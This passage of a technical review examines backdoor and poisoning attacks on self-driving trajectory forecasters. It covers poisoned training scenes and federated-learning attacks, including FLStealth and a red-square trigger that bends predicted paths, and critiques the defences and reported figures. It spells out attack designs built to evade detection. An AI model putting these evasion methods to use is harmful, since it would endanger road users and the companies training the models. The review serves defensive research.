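A forecast is always wrong by some distance, so Pourkeshavarz and colleagues had to decide how much additional error counts as a successful attack. They compare the poisoned forecaster with a clean one, scene by scene:

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary scenes in which the poisoned forecaster's error is less than 0.5 m worse than the clean forecaster's.
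- The attack success rate is the share of triggered scenes in which its error is more than 1 m worse.

The 1 m threshold assumes a lane 3.7 m wide and a car 1.7 m wide. A car in the middle of the lane has (3.7 − 1.7) / 2 = 1 m to spare on each side, so a sideways shift of more than 1 m puts part of the car over the line. The threshold for clean scenes is stricter because it is meant to reflect what a company might notice.

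This margin shrinks quickly on narrower streets. Messaoud and colleagues assumed lanes as narrow as 2.8 m and a car 1.77 m wide, which leaves about 0.5 m on each side of a centered car. On such a street, a forecast could have the car touching the line and still count as accurate on a clean scene.

A more serious problem is that ADE and FDE do not measure the direction of an error, so a forecast that puts the car 1.5 m too far ahead in its own lane counts as a successful attack. The success rate also measures only whether the forecast became worse, regardless of whether it matched the future the attacker chose, so it does not show that the attacker can control the forecast.

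The exact thresholds matter less. In a supplement, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tightened the limit for clean scenes to 0.25 m and raised the limit for attacks to 2 m, and both scores stayed above 84%. The supplement's table appears to swap the labels of the two measures, but that doesn't change this result.

### Results at a 5% poisoning rate

The researchers attacked two forecasters on nuScenes and four on Argoverse, always using a surrogate with a different design from the forecaster under attack. For each forecaster, the table lists the surrogate that produced the highest success rate. The middle three columns show ADE in metres.

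| Forecaster and dataset | Before poisoning | Poisoned, clean scenes | Poisoned, triggered scenes | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT, Argoverse | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.67 | 95.3% | 91.1% |
| TNT, Argoverse | 0.95 | 1.14 | 3.61 | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| LaneGCN, Argoverse | 0.71 | 1.12 | 2.92 | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| MMTransformer, Argoverse | 0.70 | 1.49 | 3.05 | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| PGP, nuScenes | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.67 | 91.0% | 74.2% |
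| LaPred, nuScenes | 1.22 | 1.47 | 2.98 | 89.1% | 77.0% |

HiVT was the most accurate forecaster on Argoverse before the attack and also the most vulnerable. The attack raised its error on clean scenes by only 9 cm, which few companies would notice, but raised its error on triggered scenes to 3.67 m, about the width of a lane.

The paper calls these errors ADE, but they are probably minADE, given how low they are before poisoning. If so, the attack on HiVT is stronger than it looks, because even the best candidate trajectory was off by more than 3 m on average.

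The researchers describe the attack as unnoticeable, which fits HiVT and PGP much better than MMTransformer. MMTransformer's error on clean scenes roughly doubled with every surrogate they tried. TNT's error also more than doubled, to 2.09 m, when HiVT was the surrogate. These models are well known and have published scores on public data, so anyone who trained one and got twice the usual error would look for a fault.

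The gap between 0.66 and 3.67 m may also overstate the effect of the poisoning, because part of the 3.67 m could come from the trigger alone. The researchers designed the trigger to mislead a forecaster, and Zhang and colleagues had found in 2022 that a small, drivable change to a vehicle's past trajectory can do that without any poisoning. The researchers accounted for this in the success rate by running the clean forecaster on the same triggered scenes, but they do not report its average error there.

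### Less data, more cars and other kinds of map

The attack still works when the attacker can see only part of the training data. With access to half of it, the success rate fell from 91.1% to 86.1% against HiVT and from 78.6% to 72.4% against MMTransformer. Clean accuracy fell more, by 12 and 14 percentage points respectively, so the limited access mainly made the attack easier to notice.

Giving the surrogate the same architecture as the victim raised the success rate only slightly, to 96.2% for HiVT and 85.9% for MMTransformer. Image attacks seem to depend much more on matching the victim's architecture. In Souri and colleagues' experiments, an attack designed on one type of network worked 85% of the time against that type, but only about 30% of the time against two others, unless the attacker used several surrogates together. One likely reason for the difference is that Souri and colleagues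 counted only the attacker's chosen label as a success, whereas Pourkeshavarz and colleagues counted any forecast that became more than 1 m worse.

The test with several attacking cars is harder to interpret. According to Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, using the four vehicles nearest to the ego vehicle instead of one raised the success rate against HiVT from 91.1% to 98.0% and cut clean accuracy from 95.3% to 71.3%. But the twelve success rates in their table for two, three and four cars match, to two decimal places, those in their table for poisoning rates of 10%, 20% and 50%. The experiments are different, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. The fall in clean accuracy is not among the duplicated figures and suggests a trigger with many cars would be easier to detect.

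Most recent forecasting models take the map as lists of points, but some take it as an image seen from above. The researchers designed poisoned scenes with PGP, which uses points, and tested them on Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, which use images. They report high accuracy on clean scenes and a high attack success rate at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Changing the map format would therefore not protect a company, because both formats describe the same bent road.

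The supplement also includes a test with random noise, meant to imitate imperfect driving and sensing, but nobody drove the trigger in a real car. Because the labels are swapped, it is unclear whether the success rate with noise was 90% or 83%.

### Gradient shaping and other defences

The main defence the researchers tested is gradient shaping. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. They proposed limiting the size of every gradient and adding random noise during training, so that a few unusual examples cannot dominate. A defender can do this without knowing which examples are poisoned.

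The defence reduced the attack's success rate only from 91.1% to 88.5% against HiVT and from 78.6% to 74.0% against MMTransformer, and clean accuracy dropped by 2 to 3 percentage points. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues think the defence failed because the bent scenes are rare but realistic. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about driving agents with backdoors triggered by other cars' manoeuvres. In their simulations, the poisoned agents failed every triggered run with or without the defence, and the researchers suggest that the poisoned data didn't produce abnormal gradients.

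The test on forecasters used fairly mild settings, though, with limits and noise levels taken from Hong and colleagues, who had worked with shopping records and small images. Stronger settings might remove more of the backdoor but also harm the forecasts more. In Souri and colleagues' image experiments, a defence of this type cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 13%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 70%. Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off for a forecaster.

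The supplement by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues reports a second defence, smoothing the recorded tracks before training. The attack's success rate against HiVT stayed at 88.4%, and the researchers conclude that smoothing is ineffective. But the poisoned forecaster's error on clean scenes rose from 0.75 m to 2.18 m. Smoothing alone can't explain this increase, because it raised the error of an unpoisoned HiVT only from 0.66 m to 0.78 m. A company that smoothed its data would still have trained a compromised forecaster, but would probably have found it too inaccurate to put in a car.

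Without the lane changes, smoothing reduced the success rate to 64%. This is the best evidence that the disguise helps the attack succeed against a defence. The researchers did not report results for the undisguised attack without smoothing, so it is unclear how much the lane changes contribute when there is no defence.

It is also unclear whether the training data contains the trigger, and therefore what a defender should look for. The paper argues that smoothing cannot help because the trigger is not directly visible in the training data. The bi-level formula supports this, since the victim trains on the original past x and the trigger x′ appears only later. Souri and colleagues used gradient alignment to create such a backdoor with training pictures that never contained the trigger. But the paper's overview describes poisoned scenes in which the vehicle's past has been altered, and the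 supplement attributes the smoothing result to the triggers' similarity to normal driving. A reviewer could search the tracks for the trigger if it is in the data, but otherwise the only evidence is the bent lanes and the paths along them.

For a third test, the researchers plotted the internal representations of a poisoned AgentFormer in two dimensions, because backdoored models often represent poisoned and clean examples differently. They saw no separate clusters. One plot of one model is weak evidence, since reducing the data to two dimensions can hide a separation. However, *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* found that backdoors in image models with continuous outputs are hard to isolate because they depend on the activity of all the neurons in the internal representation, which is a reason to expect similar difficulty here.

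As of October 2026, no later defence appears to have been tested against this attack. The attention filter in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models with Backdoors* is unlikely to help, because here the target vehicle itself carries the trigger, and a filter cannot remove the vehicle whose path the model must predict. Hiding other vehicles during training should fail for the same reason.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) instead calculates an upper limit on the error that any poisoning of a given strength could cause. In one test, on a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image, the limit became looser as the number of possibly poisoned examples grew. The test also assumed that most of the network had been trained on clean data and that the attacker could falsify only the correct answers, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who also alters the map.

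### What the attacker needs

The attack by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues is black-box only with respect to the victim's model. Even in the most restricted test, the attacker has half of the training dataset. The lowest reported poisoning rate is 5%, or about 10,000 altered scenes on Argoverse.

Souri and colleagues assumed a victim who trains on pictures collected from the internet, where anyone can publish an altered photograph. Car companies don't usually get driving scenes with detailed lane maps that way. An outside annotator, the attacker that Chen and colleagues propose, might be able to change tracks but not necessarily the map.

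An edited map can also be detected by comparing it with other data. A company that keeps a single map of each city could check every training scene against it, and a lane displaced by several metres would be obvious. Other recordings of the same street, and the camera and lidar data from the altered scene, would also show the road in its usual place. The researchers tested none of these comparisons. They would be easy to automate, and unlike the map check in the previous section, they would not depend on whether the vehicle stays on the road. The disguise is therefore most convincing when the victim receives finished scenes, each with its own piece of map, and has no other data to compare them with.

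The researchers illustrate the danger with a drawing in which the ego vehicle changes its plan to avoid the attacker's car. Their experiments test only the forecast and include no planner, so they do not establish how often an error of 3.67 m would make the ego vehicle brake or swerve.

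## Corrupted model updates in federated training on the Zenseact Open Dataset

In federated learning, vehicles train the shared model themselves, so an attacker who controls a participating car can send the server any update they like without needing access to a company's dataset. In May 2024, Garg and colleagues measured how much four attacker-controlled cars out of 40 could degrade a network that predicts the ego vehicle's own path. When the server simply averaged the updates, the most powerful attack raised the error from about 3 metres to more than 300 billion metres.

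No company would put such a model in a car, so the experiment is more useful as a comparison of defences. Most rules for detecting unusual updates failed against this attack, but a rule that tested each car's model on images held by the server stopped it.

### Federated averaging

The standard way to combine updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg. After the selected vehicles have trained the current model and returned their versions, the server averages the parameters and sends out the result in the next round. Vehicles with more data count for more in the average. In the version that Viala Bellander and Ghafir (2023), in *Towards Federated Fleet Learning Leveraging Unannotated Data*, describe,

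new model = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₖ/n)·wₖ.

Here w₁ is the list of parameters from the first vehicle, n₁ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total for all k vehicles in the round.

A plain average does not limit a single vehicle's influence. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and nine of ten equally weighted vehicles return 0.51. If the tenth returns 100, the new value is about 10.5. If the server relies on vehicles to report how many examples they have, a dishonest vehicle could also exaggerate its number.

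Carmakers are interested in federated learning because their customers' cars encounter far more traffic than a test fleet. Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, say one connected, automated vehicle generates 20 to 40 terabytes of raw data per day. A small image network has a few million parameters, so an update is roughly 10 to 20 megabytes. The real reduction in uploads would be smaller than these figures imply, because no company would upload everything a car records. The company would also need less central storage.

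Privacy is another reason to use federated learning. In *Federated learning for trajectory prediction*, which describes a thesis project at Volvo Cars, Olander and Johansson name data-transfer costs and privacy regulations as the main obstacles to using data from every car on the road. Federated learning doesn't remove the privacy problem entirely, and in the finished thesis, *Trajectory Prediction for Automotive Applications using Federated Learning* (2023), they warn that someone could infer the underlying data from a model update. Viala Bellander and Ghafir mention that in 2023 the Swedish privacy authority was still examining whether the method complied with European data protection law.

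The Volvo thesis also shows what a carmaker might gain from federated training. Johansson and Olander trained a model on nuScenes to predict the motion of other vehicles and found that federated training performed about as well as training on a central computer. Combining data from Boston and Singapore gave substantially better forecasts than using data from either city alone. Their experiments did not include attackers.

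### The images and the path

Zenseact, a Swedish company that develops driving software, recorded the Zenseact Open Dataset with its cars across Europe over two years. The dataset has three parts. The frames are more than 100,000 individual traffic scenes, which Zenseact selected to cover a wide range of driving conditions. The sequences are for learning how a scene changes over time, and the drives are for longer tasks such as mapping and planning.

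Garg and colleagues used only the frames, each of which has a camera image, with blurred faces and number plates, and a record of the car's path from satellite and motion sensors. According to Viala Bellander and Ghafir, whose labelling method the experiment follows, these sensors log the position 100 times per second with an accuracy of about 1 cm.

For each image, the software marks 17 points along the recorded path as the correct answer. In the thesis, the points beyond 40 m are at 50, 60, 70, 80, 95, 110, 125, 145 and 165 m. The formula in the paper by Garg and colleagues puts the thirteenth point at 275 m instead of 95 m, probably because of a misprint.

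A frame is usable only if the recorded path is long enough. Viala Bellander and Ghafir removed 17,705 frames because the software could not place all 17 points, and Garg and colleagues had about 80,000 usable images left after removing incomplete and faulty data. The length requirement probably removes a lot of slow traffic.

Most of the remaining paths are easy to predict. By Viala Bellander and Ghafir's count, about two thirds of the usable training frames show a roughly straight path. They discarded many of these frames to balance the data, but Garg and colleagues do not mention doing so. If Garg and colleagues kept the natural mix, their average error mainly reflects straight driving and could hide poor performance in turns.

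MobileNet-V3, a compact image network designed for phones, makes the prediction. Garg and colleagues started with a version trained on ordinary photographs and changed its final layers to produce 51 numbers, three coordinates for each of the 17 points. Some error is unavoidable even without an attack, because the network uses a single image, which doesn't show how other vehicles were moving a moment earlier or which way the driver means to turn at a junction.

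### How many attackers the server picks

The simulation ran for 30 rounds with 40 vehicles, four of them malicious. In each round, the server picked ten vehicles at random, and each made three training passes over 60 images. Every vehicle got new images in each round, because a real car has limited storage and would have to discard old recordings. Only a quarter of the vehicles took part in each round, so the shared model was trained on about 18,000 of the 72,000 training images.

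The number of attackers in a round depends on chance. The probability that the server picks exactly k of the four is

C(10, k) · C(30, 4 − k) / C(40, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula counts the ways to place k attackers among the ten chosen vehicles and the others among the remaining 30.

| Attackers in the round | Probability | Expected number of rounds out of 30 |
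|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| 1 | 44.4% | 13.3 |
| 2 | 21.4% | 6.4 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.1 |

On average, a round includes one attacker. About 30% of rounds include none, and about 4% include three or more. A full run has a 72% chance of including at least one round with three or more. A single bad round can do lasting harm because the next round starts with the damaged model.

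### Four ways to damage the model

All the attacks in this part of the study are untargeted. The paper refers to five of them but reports scores for four.

In label flipping, the malicious car trains normally but on false labels. Garg and colleagues multiplied the recorded path by −100, so a point 20 m ahead of the car moved to 2 km behind it. A milder change, such as swapping left and right, might be harder to detect. *FedTrident* (2026), a study of federated models that classify road conditions, points out that altering labels requires much less skill and computing power than manipulating millions of parameters directly.

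The malicious car uses gradient ascent, which reverses the training procedure by adjusting the model's parameters to increase the error instead of reducing it.

Weight shuffling, which Garg and colleagues call the model shuffling attack, reorders parameters inside the network. They shuffled 100 randomly chosen rows of parameters in each linear layer. The attack is meant to spoil the shared model without noticeably changing the error of the malicious car's own model. This can work because a network produces the same output if its artificial neurons change places and keep their connections. But the server averages parameters by position, so it then mixes unrelated parameters.

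Garg and colleagues designed the fourth attack, FLStealth, to get past defences that look for unusual updates. The malicious car first trains an honest model on its own images. It then trains a second, harmful model to minimise

−κ · (prediction error of the harmful model) + (mean squared difference between the parameters of the two models).

The first term rewards the harmful model for making large errors, and the second penalises it for moving away from the honest model. The constant κ sets the trade-off between the two, and a smaller κ keeps the harmful model closer to the honest one.

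The researchers set κ to 10⁻⁹ because the squared difference between two models is usually tiny compared with the prediction error. A 1,000 m increase in the error then offsets a change of 0.001 in every parameter, since 10⁻⁹ × 1,000 = 0.001² = 10⁻⁶. An honest car can change a parameter by several thousandths in one round, according to a rough estimate from the training settings, so a change of 0.001 could pass for an ordinary difference between two cars.

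FLStealth is a white-box attack, but the attacker doesn't have to steal the model, because the server sends the full model to every participating car. The attacker needs only this model and some driving images.

### How the server chooses updates

Garg and colleagues tested eight robust aggregation rules. Five of them look for updates that differ too much from the rest or from a trusted example:

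- Krum measures the distance between every pair of updates and keeps only the update that is closest to its neighbours.
- Multi-Krum uses the same measure but averages the best six updates.
- Trimmed mean sorts the updates by magnitude, removes the two largest and the two smallest, and averages the rest.
- PCA Defence uses principal component analysis, which reduces each update to a few numbers that capture the main differences between them, and excludes four clients as outliers.
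- FLTrust compares each update with one that the server has trained itself, and gives more weight to similar updates.

The other three rules measure how well the models predict, using a separate set of images held by the server:

- Loss Defense tests each car's model before averaging and removes the four with the largest errors.
- LFR, short for loss-function-based rejection, tests the averaged model. It checks how the error changes when the server leaves out each car, and removes four cars on that basis.
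- LossFusion runs LFR and Loss Defense separately and keeps whichever final model has the smaller error on the server's images.

A company can collect the server's images with its own test cars, so these three rules do not require customers to share their recordings.

### The scores

The table shows the prediction error on clean test images (lower is better). This error is the sum of the errors along each axis rather than the straight-line distance. Garg and colleagues averaged it over the 17 points, the last ten rounds and ten separate runs.

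| Server's rule | No attack | Label flipping | Gradient ascent | Weight shuffling | FLStealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 3.11 | 7.92 | 250 | 4.40 | 3.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Krum | 3.56 | 3.38 | 3.52 | 3.46 | 5.42 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.46 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 4.69 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.16 | 4.02 | 7.55 | 3.18 | 3.3 × 10⁶ |
| PCA Defence | 3.26 | 3.40 | 4.74 | 3.19 | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| FLTrust | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.77 | 3.13 | 484 |
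| LFR | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.99 | 3.07 | 42.5 |
| Loss Defense | 3.03 | 3.07 | 3.10 | 4.44 | 3.03 |
| LossFusion | 2.99 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

Without a defence, the score under FLStealth, if read in metres, is more than twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The score can be this large because the last layer of this network has no limit on its output. The forecaster in Johansson and Olander's thesis chooses from a fixed set of paths, so a similar attack could make it choose a bad path, but not one that long.

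A company would notice an error of this size at once and could return to an earlier version of the model, so the attack would waste time and money without endangering anyone. Garg and colleagues did not test this simple precaution. The score of 5.42 under Krum, about 50% worse than Krum's normal score, is more worrying in one respect, because a company without a clean run for comparison might blame the difficulty of the task.

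Small differences in the table are probably due to chance. Krum scored 0.18 better under label flipping than with no attack, and training on false answers is unlikely to have improved the model. The table also gives no measure of the variation between runs, so it is unclear whether LossFusion predicts better than plain averaging when there is no attacker.

### Similar parameters, different predictions

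Krum, Multi-Krum, PCA Defence and FLTrust rely on harmful updates looking different from honest ones. These defences worked fairly well against label flipping, because a car that trains on paths 100 times too long and in the wrong direction sends back an unusual update. FLStealth avoids detection by keeping its update close to an honest one.

The distance between two models is a poor measure of the difference in their predictions. A small random change to every parameter may have almost no effect, because many of the changes cancel out. The attacker uses training to find small changes that reinforce each other from one layer to the next. Trimmed mean has a similar weakness, because it removes only extreme updates and FLStealth doesn't need to produce one.

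The researchers do not explain why Krum and Multi-Krum limited the damage much better than FLTrust. One possible reason is that damage builds up over several rounds. Krum replaces the whole model with one car's version, and when that car is honest, the replacement may undo some of the harm from the previous round.

Loss Defense works against FLStealth because it measures the loss, which the attacker is trying to increase. A harmful model that makes large errors on the attacker's images will usually make large errors on the server's images too, however similar its parameters are to those of an honest model. Garg and colleagues note that a smaller κ would make FLStealth harder for Loss Defense to detect but also reduce the damage.

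This defense protects only against damage that shows up on the server's images. If those images included no snow, for example, an attacker might make the model worse in snow without being caught. The defense also does not stop the backdoor in the same paper, which leaves predictions on clean images accurate.

Loss Defense has a different weakness against weight shuffling, where its score was 4.44, no better than with plain averaging. A car's shuffled model can still predict well when the server tests it alone, and the harm appears only after averaging. LFR tests the averaged model and kept the score at 3.07. LossFusion therefore combines the two rules, and none of the four attacks raised its score noticeably.

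### When LFR removes honest cars

LFR also uses the server's images, but FLStealth still raised LFR's score to 42.5. Garg and colleagues found that the attack rarely got past LFR, and only when at least two attackers were present. About 26% of rounds include that many attackers, according to the sampling calculation.

LFR can fail when two harmful updates partly cancel each other out. For example, in a model with a single parameter whose best value is 0, eight honest cars might return 0, one attacker +12 and another −10. The average is 0.2, which is nearly right. If LFR leaves out the first attacker, the average becomes −1.1, and if it leaves out the second, it becomes +1.3. Leaving out an honest car changes it only to 0.22.

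LFR removes cars one after another, so in this example it keeps both attackers and removes four honest cars. The average of the remaining six is 0.33, which is worse than before. Removing both attackers would have given exactly 0, but LFR never tests that combination. Testing every group of four would solve this problem but require more computation, since there are 210 ways to choose four cars from ten.

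### What Krum costs without an attacker

A company would have to run its defence even when no car is sending corrupted updates. With no attacker, Krum's score was 3.56, about 14% worse than plain averaging at 3.11. Multi-Krum's was 3.46, about 11% worse. Both rules also stayed above 3.3 under the three simpler attacks, so the worse scores are probably not due to chance.

Part of the explanation for Krum's result is that it discards nine of the ten updates. Each round's new model therefore reflects 60 images from one car, although the ten cars trained on 600 in total. Viala Bellander and Ghafir's results suggest that combining training from several cars reduces error a lot. In their test with five cars and no attackers, the error was 1.95 with federated training and 2.54 when each car trained alone. They calculated the error differently, so these figures are not comparable with the scores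 in the table.

Multi-Krum and Loss Defense both average six updates, but Loss Defense scored 3.03, so discarding data does not explain Multi-Krum's score. The scores may differ because the two methods discard different updates. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that most resemble one another, which may favour cars that have recorded ordinary driving and exclude cars whose data would improve the model more. The experiment does not show which images the excluded cars had.

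### Random data and a known number of attackers

Garg and colleagues divided the images among the simulated cars at random, so every car had a mixture of countries, seasons and road types. This mixture makes the honest updates unusually similar. They acknowledge that the random division is unrealistic, because consecutive images from a real car show much the same weather and surroundings, and they left a more realistic division for later work.

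With real data, honest cars would differ much more. A car in northern Norway in January might send an update that looks suspicious next to those from cars in Italy, and its model might do badly on the server's images if most of them show dry roads. Excluding it would defeat much of the purpose of federated learning, since the improvement Johansson and Olander measured came from combining data from different places. *FedTrident* observes that variation in the cars' data also makes a targeted attack easier to pass off as an honest outlier.

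The researchers also set most of the defences to the true number of malicious cars. LFR, Loss Defense and PCA Defence removed four cars' updates in every round, enough even for the rare rounds in which the server picked all four attackers. The researchers acknowledge that this favours the defences. A real company would have to guess the number of attackers. Assuming one per round, the correct average here, would be too low in about a quarter of rounds, while guessing too high would discard more updates from honest cars. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) is about this problem ("Byzantine" is the field's term for participants that may send anything).

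The largest scores in the table are poor measures of how often a defence fails, because one run can dominate an average over ten. If nine runs under LFR had ended at the normal score of 3.06 and one at about 397, the average would be 42.5. For FLTrust, one run at about 4,800 would be enough to produce the reported average. The remark that FLStealth rarely got past LFR is consistent with this explanation, but the paper does not list the individual runs. The share of runs that collapsed, or the median score, would be more useful to a company choosing a defence.

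These defences also conflict with some privacy methods, because the server must examine individual updates and those methods reveal only their sum. In *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, Mia and Amini (2025) ran FLTrust's checks on hidden updates. They used multiparty computation, which lets several computers calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to each other, but the model took longer to reach a stable accuracy.

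### Later tests on federated driving models

Mia and Amini's main experiment is the broadest later comparison of defences for federated driving models. It tested 14 ways of combining updates against seven attacks, with 20 simulated cars, five of them malicious. The cars had unequal data, which is more realistic than the random division in the Zenseact experiment. But the task was to recognise traffic lights, and the attacks did not include FLStealth.

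FLTrust did much better in this study, with accuracy above 98% under every attack. This is consistent with its score of 484 on the Zenseact data, because the attacks were different and a classifier's accuracy cannot fall below zero. Plain averaging stayed above 97% accuracy under six attacks but fell to 51% under the seventh, in which malicious cars trained on images with a backdoor trigger and then enlarged their updates.

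Krum's results in the same study depended heavily on the attack. An attack designed against Krum reduced its accuracy from 98.4% to 84.3%, while no other attack reduced it below 97%. Loss Defense has not been tested on a forecaster against an attack designed to defeat it. FLStealth was designed to evade similarity checks, and an attack designed to evade tests on the server's images might do better. None of Mia and Amini's 14 methods removes cars by measuring their models' errors on such images, so their study does not cover the best defence from the Zenseact experiment.

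Other studies of malicious participants cover different tasks. *FedTrident* examines attacks that make a model mistake an uneven road for a smooth one. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) tests a cyberattack detector with false labels that mark incoming attacks as harmless. *Defense via Behavior Attestation against Attacks in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) is closer because its model predicts a number, the traffic speed on a stretch of road. In one of its tests, two malicious participants switch randomly between honest and meaningless updates, a strategy the Zenseact experiment did not include.

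Much of the research on federated training of trajectory forecasters addresses other problems. *Federated Learning-based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction against Cyberattacks* (2023) studies nearby vehicles that send false positions and speeds, which corrupts the forecaster's input rather than the model updates. *FedDDPG*, by Li, Li and colleagues, focuses on training with data spread across many vehicles. The closest in subject is *Fed-SecTP*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a framework for secure trajectory prediction that uses data from surrounding vehicles. As of October 2026, no study is known to have repeated Garg and colleagues' comparison on a forecaster, either with a realistic division of the data or with a model that predicts the paths of other vehicles.

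## A backdoor planted through federated updates, and how large its measured effect is

A server can catch most of the attacks in the previous section by testing models on its own images, but a model with a backdoor passes this test. Garg and colleagues built a backdoor, called the Off-Track Attack, for the same network, which predicts the ego vehicle's own path from a camera image. When a coloured square appears in the image, the poisoned network is meant to bend the far end of its predicted path to the right.

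With plain averaging, adding the square raised the network's error by 0.33, or about 10%. The researchers conclude that the attack gets past every defence they tried. Their scores are weaker evidence than their conclusion implies, because average error is a poor way to detect a bend and they report no scores for an unpoisoned network shown the same square.

### The square and the bend

The malicious cars alter some of their own images before taking part in training as usual. They add a red square and move the last five of the 17 path points to the right.

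Changing the square's colour or adding more squares made no difference, but changing its position or size did. A square in the centre of the image worked best, probably because it covered the road, which the network already relies on. The researchers rejected this version because it would restrict where a real attacker could stand. They placed the square at random instead, and the defences often failed to detect it.

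The square's sides were 10% of the image height. Sides of up to 16% also worked, but the attack became weaker at around 5%. A real sign looks smaller the further away it is. One that fills 16% of the image height at 5 m fills only 5% at 16 m, so it would work only over a short stretch of road unless the attacker made it very large.

The researchers also tried three false paths: a turn at the end, a straight line and a zigzag around the true path. Only the turn worked. The researchers don't explain why the other two failed, but most of the recorded paths are already nearly straight, so a straight false path would often change very little. The angle, sharpness and direction of the turn mattered less.

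If Garg and colleagues used the same distances as Viala Bellander and Ghafir, the altered points are 95 to 165 m ahead, and the false path matches the true one for the first 80 m. A car at 50 km/h would take almost seven seconds to reach the first altered point, and the network would make many new predictions in that time.

### Why 30% of the images

Garg and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 20% to 100% of a malicious car's images and chose 30%. Each car trains on 60 images per round, so a malicious car alters 18 of them.

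If the share is too small, the network doesn't learn the trigger. If it is too large, the square appears in almost all the training images, and the network learns to bend paths whether or not the square is present. The malicious car's model then performs badly on ordinary images, so the server can easily identify it.

A simplified calculation shows where this trade-off comes from. Suppose that a car's images are alike except for the square, that a share p of them has the square, and that the false path is b metres to the right of the true one. A network that ignores the square has to give the same answer for every image. If it shifts its answer s metres to the right, its average error is

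(1 − p)·s + p·(b − s).

When p is below one half, the error is smallest at s = 0, where it equals p·b. When p is above one half, the error is smallest at s = b, where it equals (1 − p)·b, but this choice also bends the path in every clean image. A network that detects the square can reduce the error to zero.

At a 30% share, learning the trigger therefore removes an error of 0.3·b. At 5% it removes only 0.05·b, so training only weakly favors learning it. The gain is just as small at 95%, because a network that bends every path is already right most of the time, and at 100% there is no gain.

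By this reasoning, training would reward the network most for learning the trigger when 50% of a car's paths are bent. But that car would also send a more unusual update, and the calculation leaves out the honest cars. The researchers give no scores for the other shares, so it is unclear how much worse 20% or 50% would have been.

### Can one update infect the whole fleet?

If the averaged model contains a backdoor, every car that receives the model in the next round gets the backdoor too. The honest cars keep training, but their images do not contain the square, so nothing in their data directly trains the network to ignore it. Garg and colleagues argue that an attacker who gets past the defence in a single round puts the backdoor in every car from then on. They add that this may help later malicious updates get through.

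Their experiment does not test this claim. The attackers stayed for all 30 rounds, and the server picked one of them per round on average, so it received about 30 malicious updates in a typical run. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoors that several participants plant together, calls success during continued poisoning "exposure". To show persistence, researchers must stop the attack and retest the model after some rounds of honest training. Twelve of the 19 studies in the review did not do this.

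A single update also has limited weight, since the shared model takes on only a tenth of each car's changes when ten cars count equally. An attacker can compensate by scaling up the update, though Garg and colleagues do not mention doing so for this attack.

Lian and colleagues found that one enlarged update, if accepted, was enough to implant a backdoor in an image classifier. The backdoor at first worked at least 90% of the time, but it faded faster than one planted with four such updates. After 100 rounds of honest training, its success rate was 22.8 percentage points lower.

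How fast a backdoor fades also depends on the task. One attack in the review, designed to last, still worked 99.5% of the time on handwritten digits after 120 honest rounds, but only 57.8% of the time on traffic signs. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists limited persistence as a weakness of backdoor attacks and describes a later attack, Chameleon, meant to keep working after the attackers leave. A company could not rely on a backdoor fading by itself, and a little extra training may not remove it either. When Lian and colleagues retrained poisoned classifiers on 100 clean images, the backdoors survived.

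Studies of vehicle networks also suggest that one malicious car is often not enough. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* tested cars that share models directly with their neighbours. With ten poisoned cars, the backdoor fooled the models in little more than 20% of cases on average. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) likewise found that their attack, which did not use a learned trigger, succeeded more often as the number of compromised cars grew. Both studies used models that classify radio messages as harmless or malicious, so the figures may be quite different for a network that predicts a path.

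### The scores

Garg and colleagues tested each model twice on the same images. The training score is the error on the ordinary images, and the backdoor score is the error after they added the square to every image. Both scores measure how far the predicted path is from the true path, so a larger difference between them suggests a stronger backdoor. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Server's rule | Training score | Backdoor score | Reported difference |
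|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 |
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.33 |
| PCA Defence | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 |
| Loss Defense | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 |

The LFR row contains an error, because 3.31 minus 2.92 is 0.39. Either the difference or one of the two scores is wrong.

The training scores show that the backdoor is well hidden. With plain averaging, the error on ordinary images was 3.19, compared with 3.11 when no car was malicious, a difference a company would hardly notice. With Multi-Krum, the error was actually lower under attack, at 3.24 instead of 3.46. Poisoned data is unlikely to have helped, so these averages can probably vary by about 0.2 for unrelated reasons.

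The differences in the last column should be more reliable than that, because both scores in a row come from the same models and the same pictures. Comparisons between rows are less certain, because they involve separate runs and the paper does not report how much the runs varied. As with the untargeted attacks, a single run could also account for most of an average. Lian and colleagues found that some backdoor attacks tend to either work or fail completely, and they recommend reporting every run.

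### What a rise of 0.33 means

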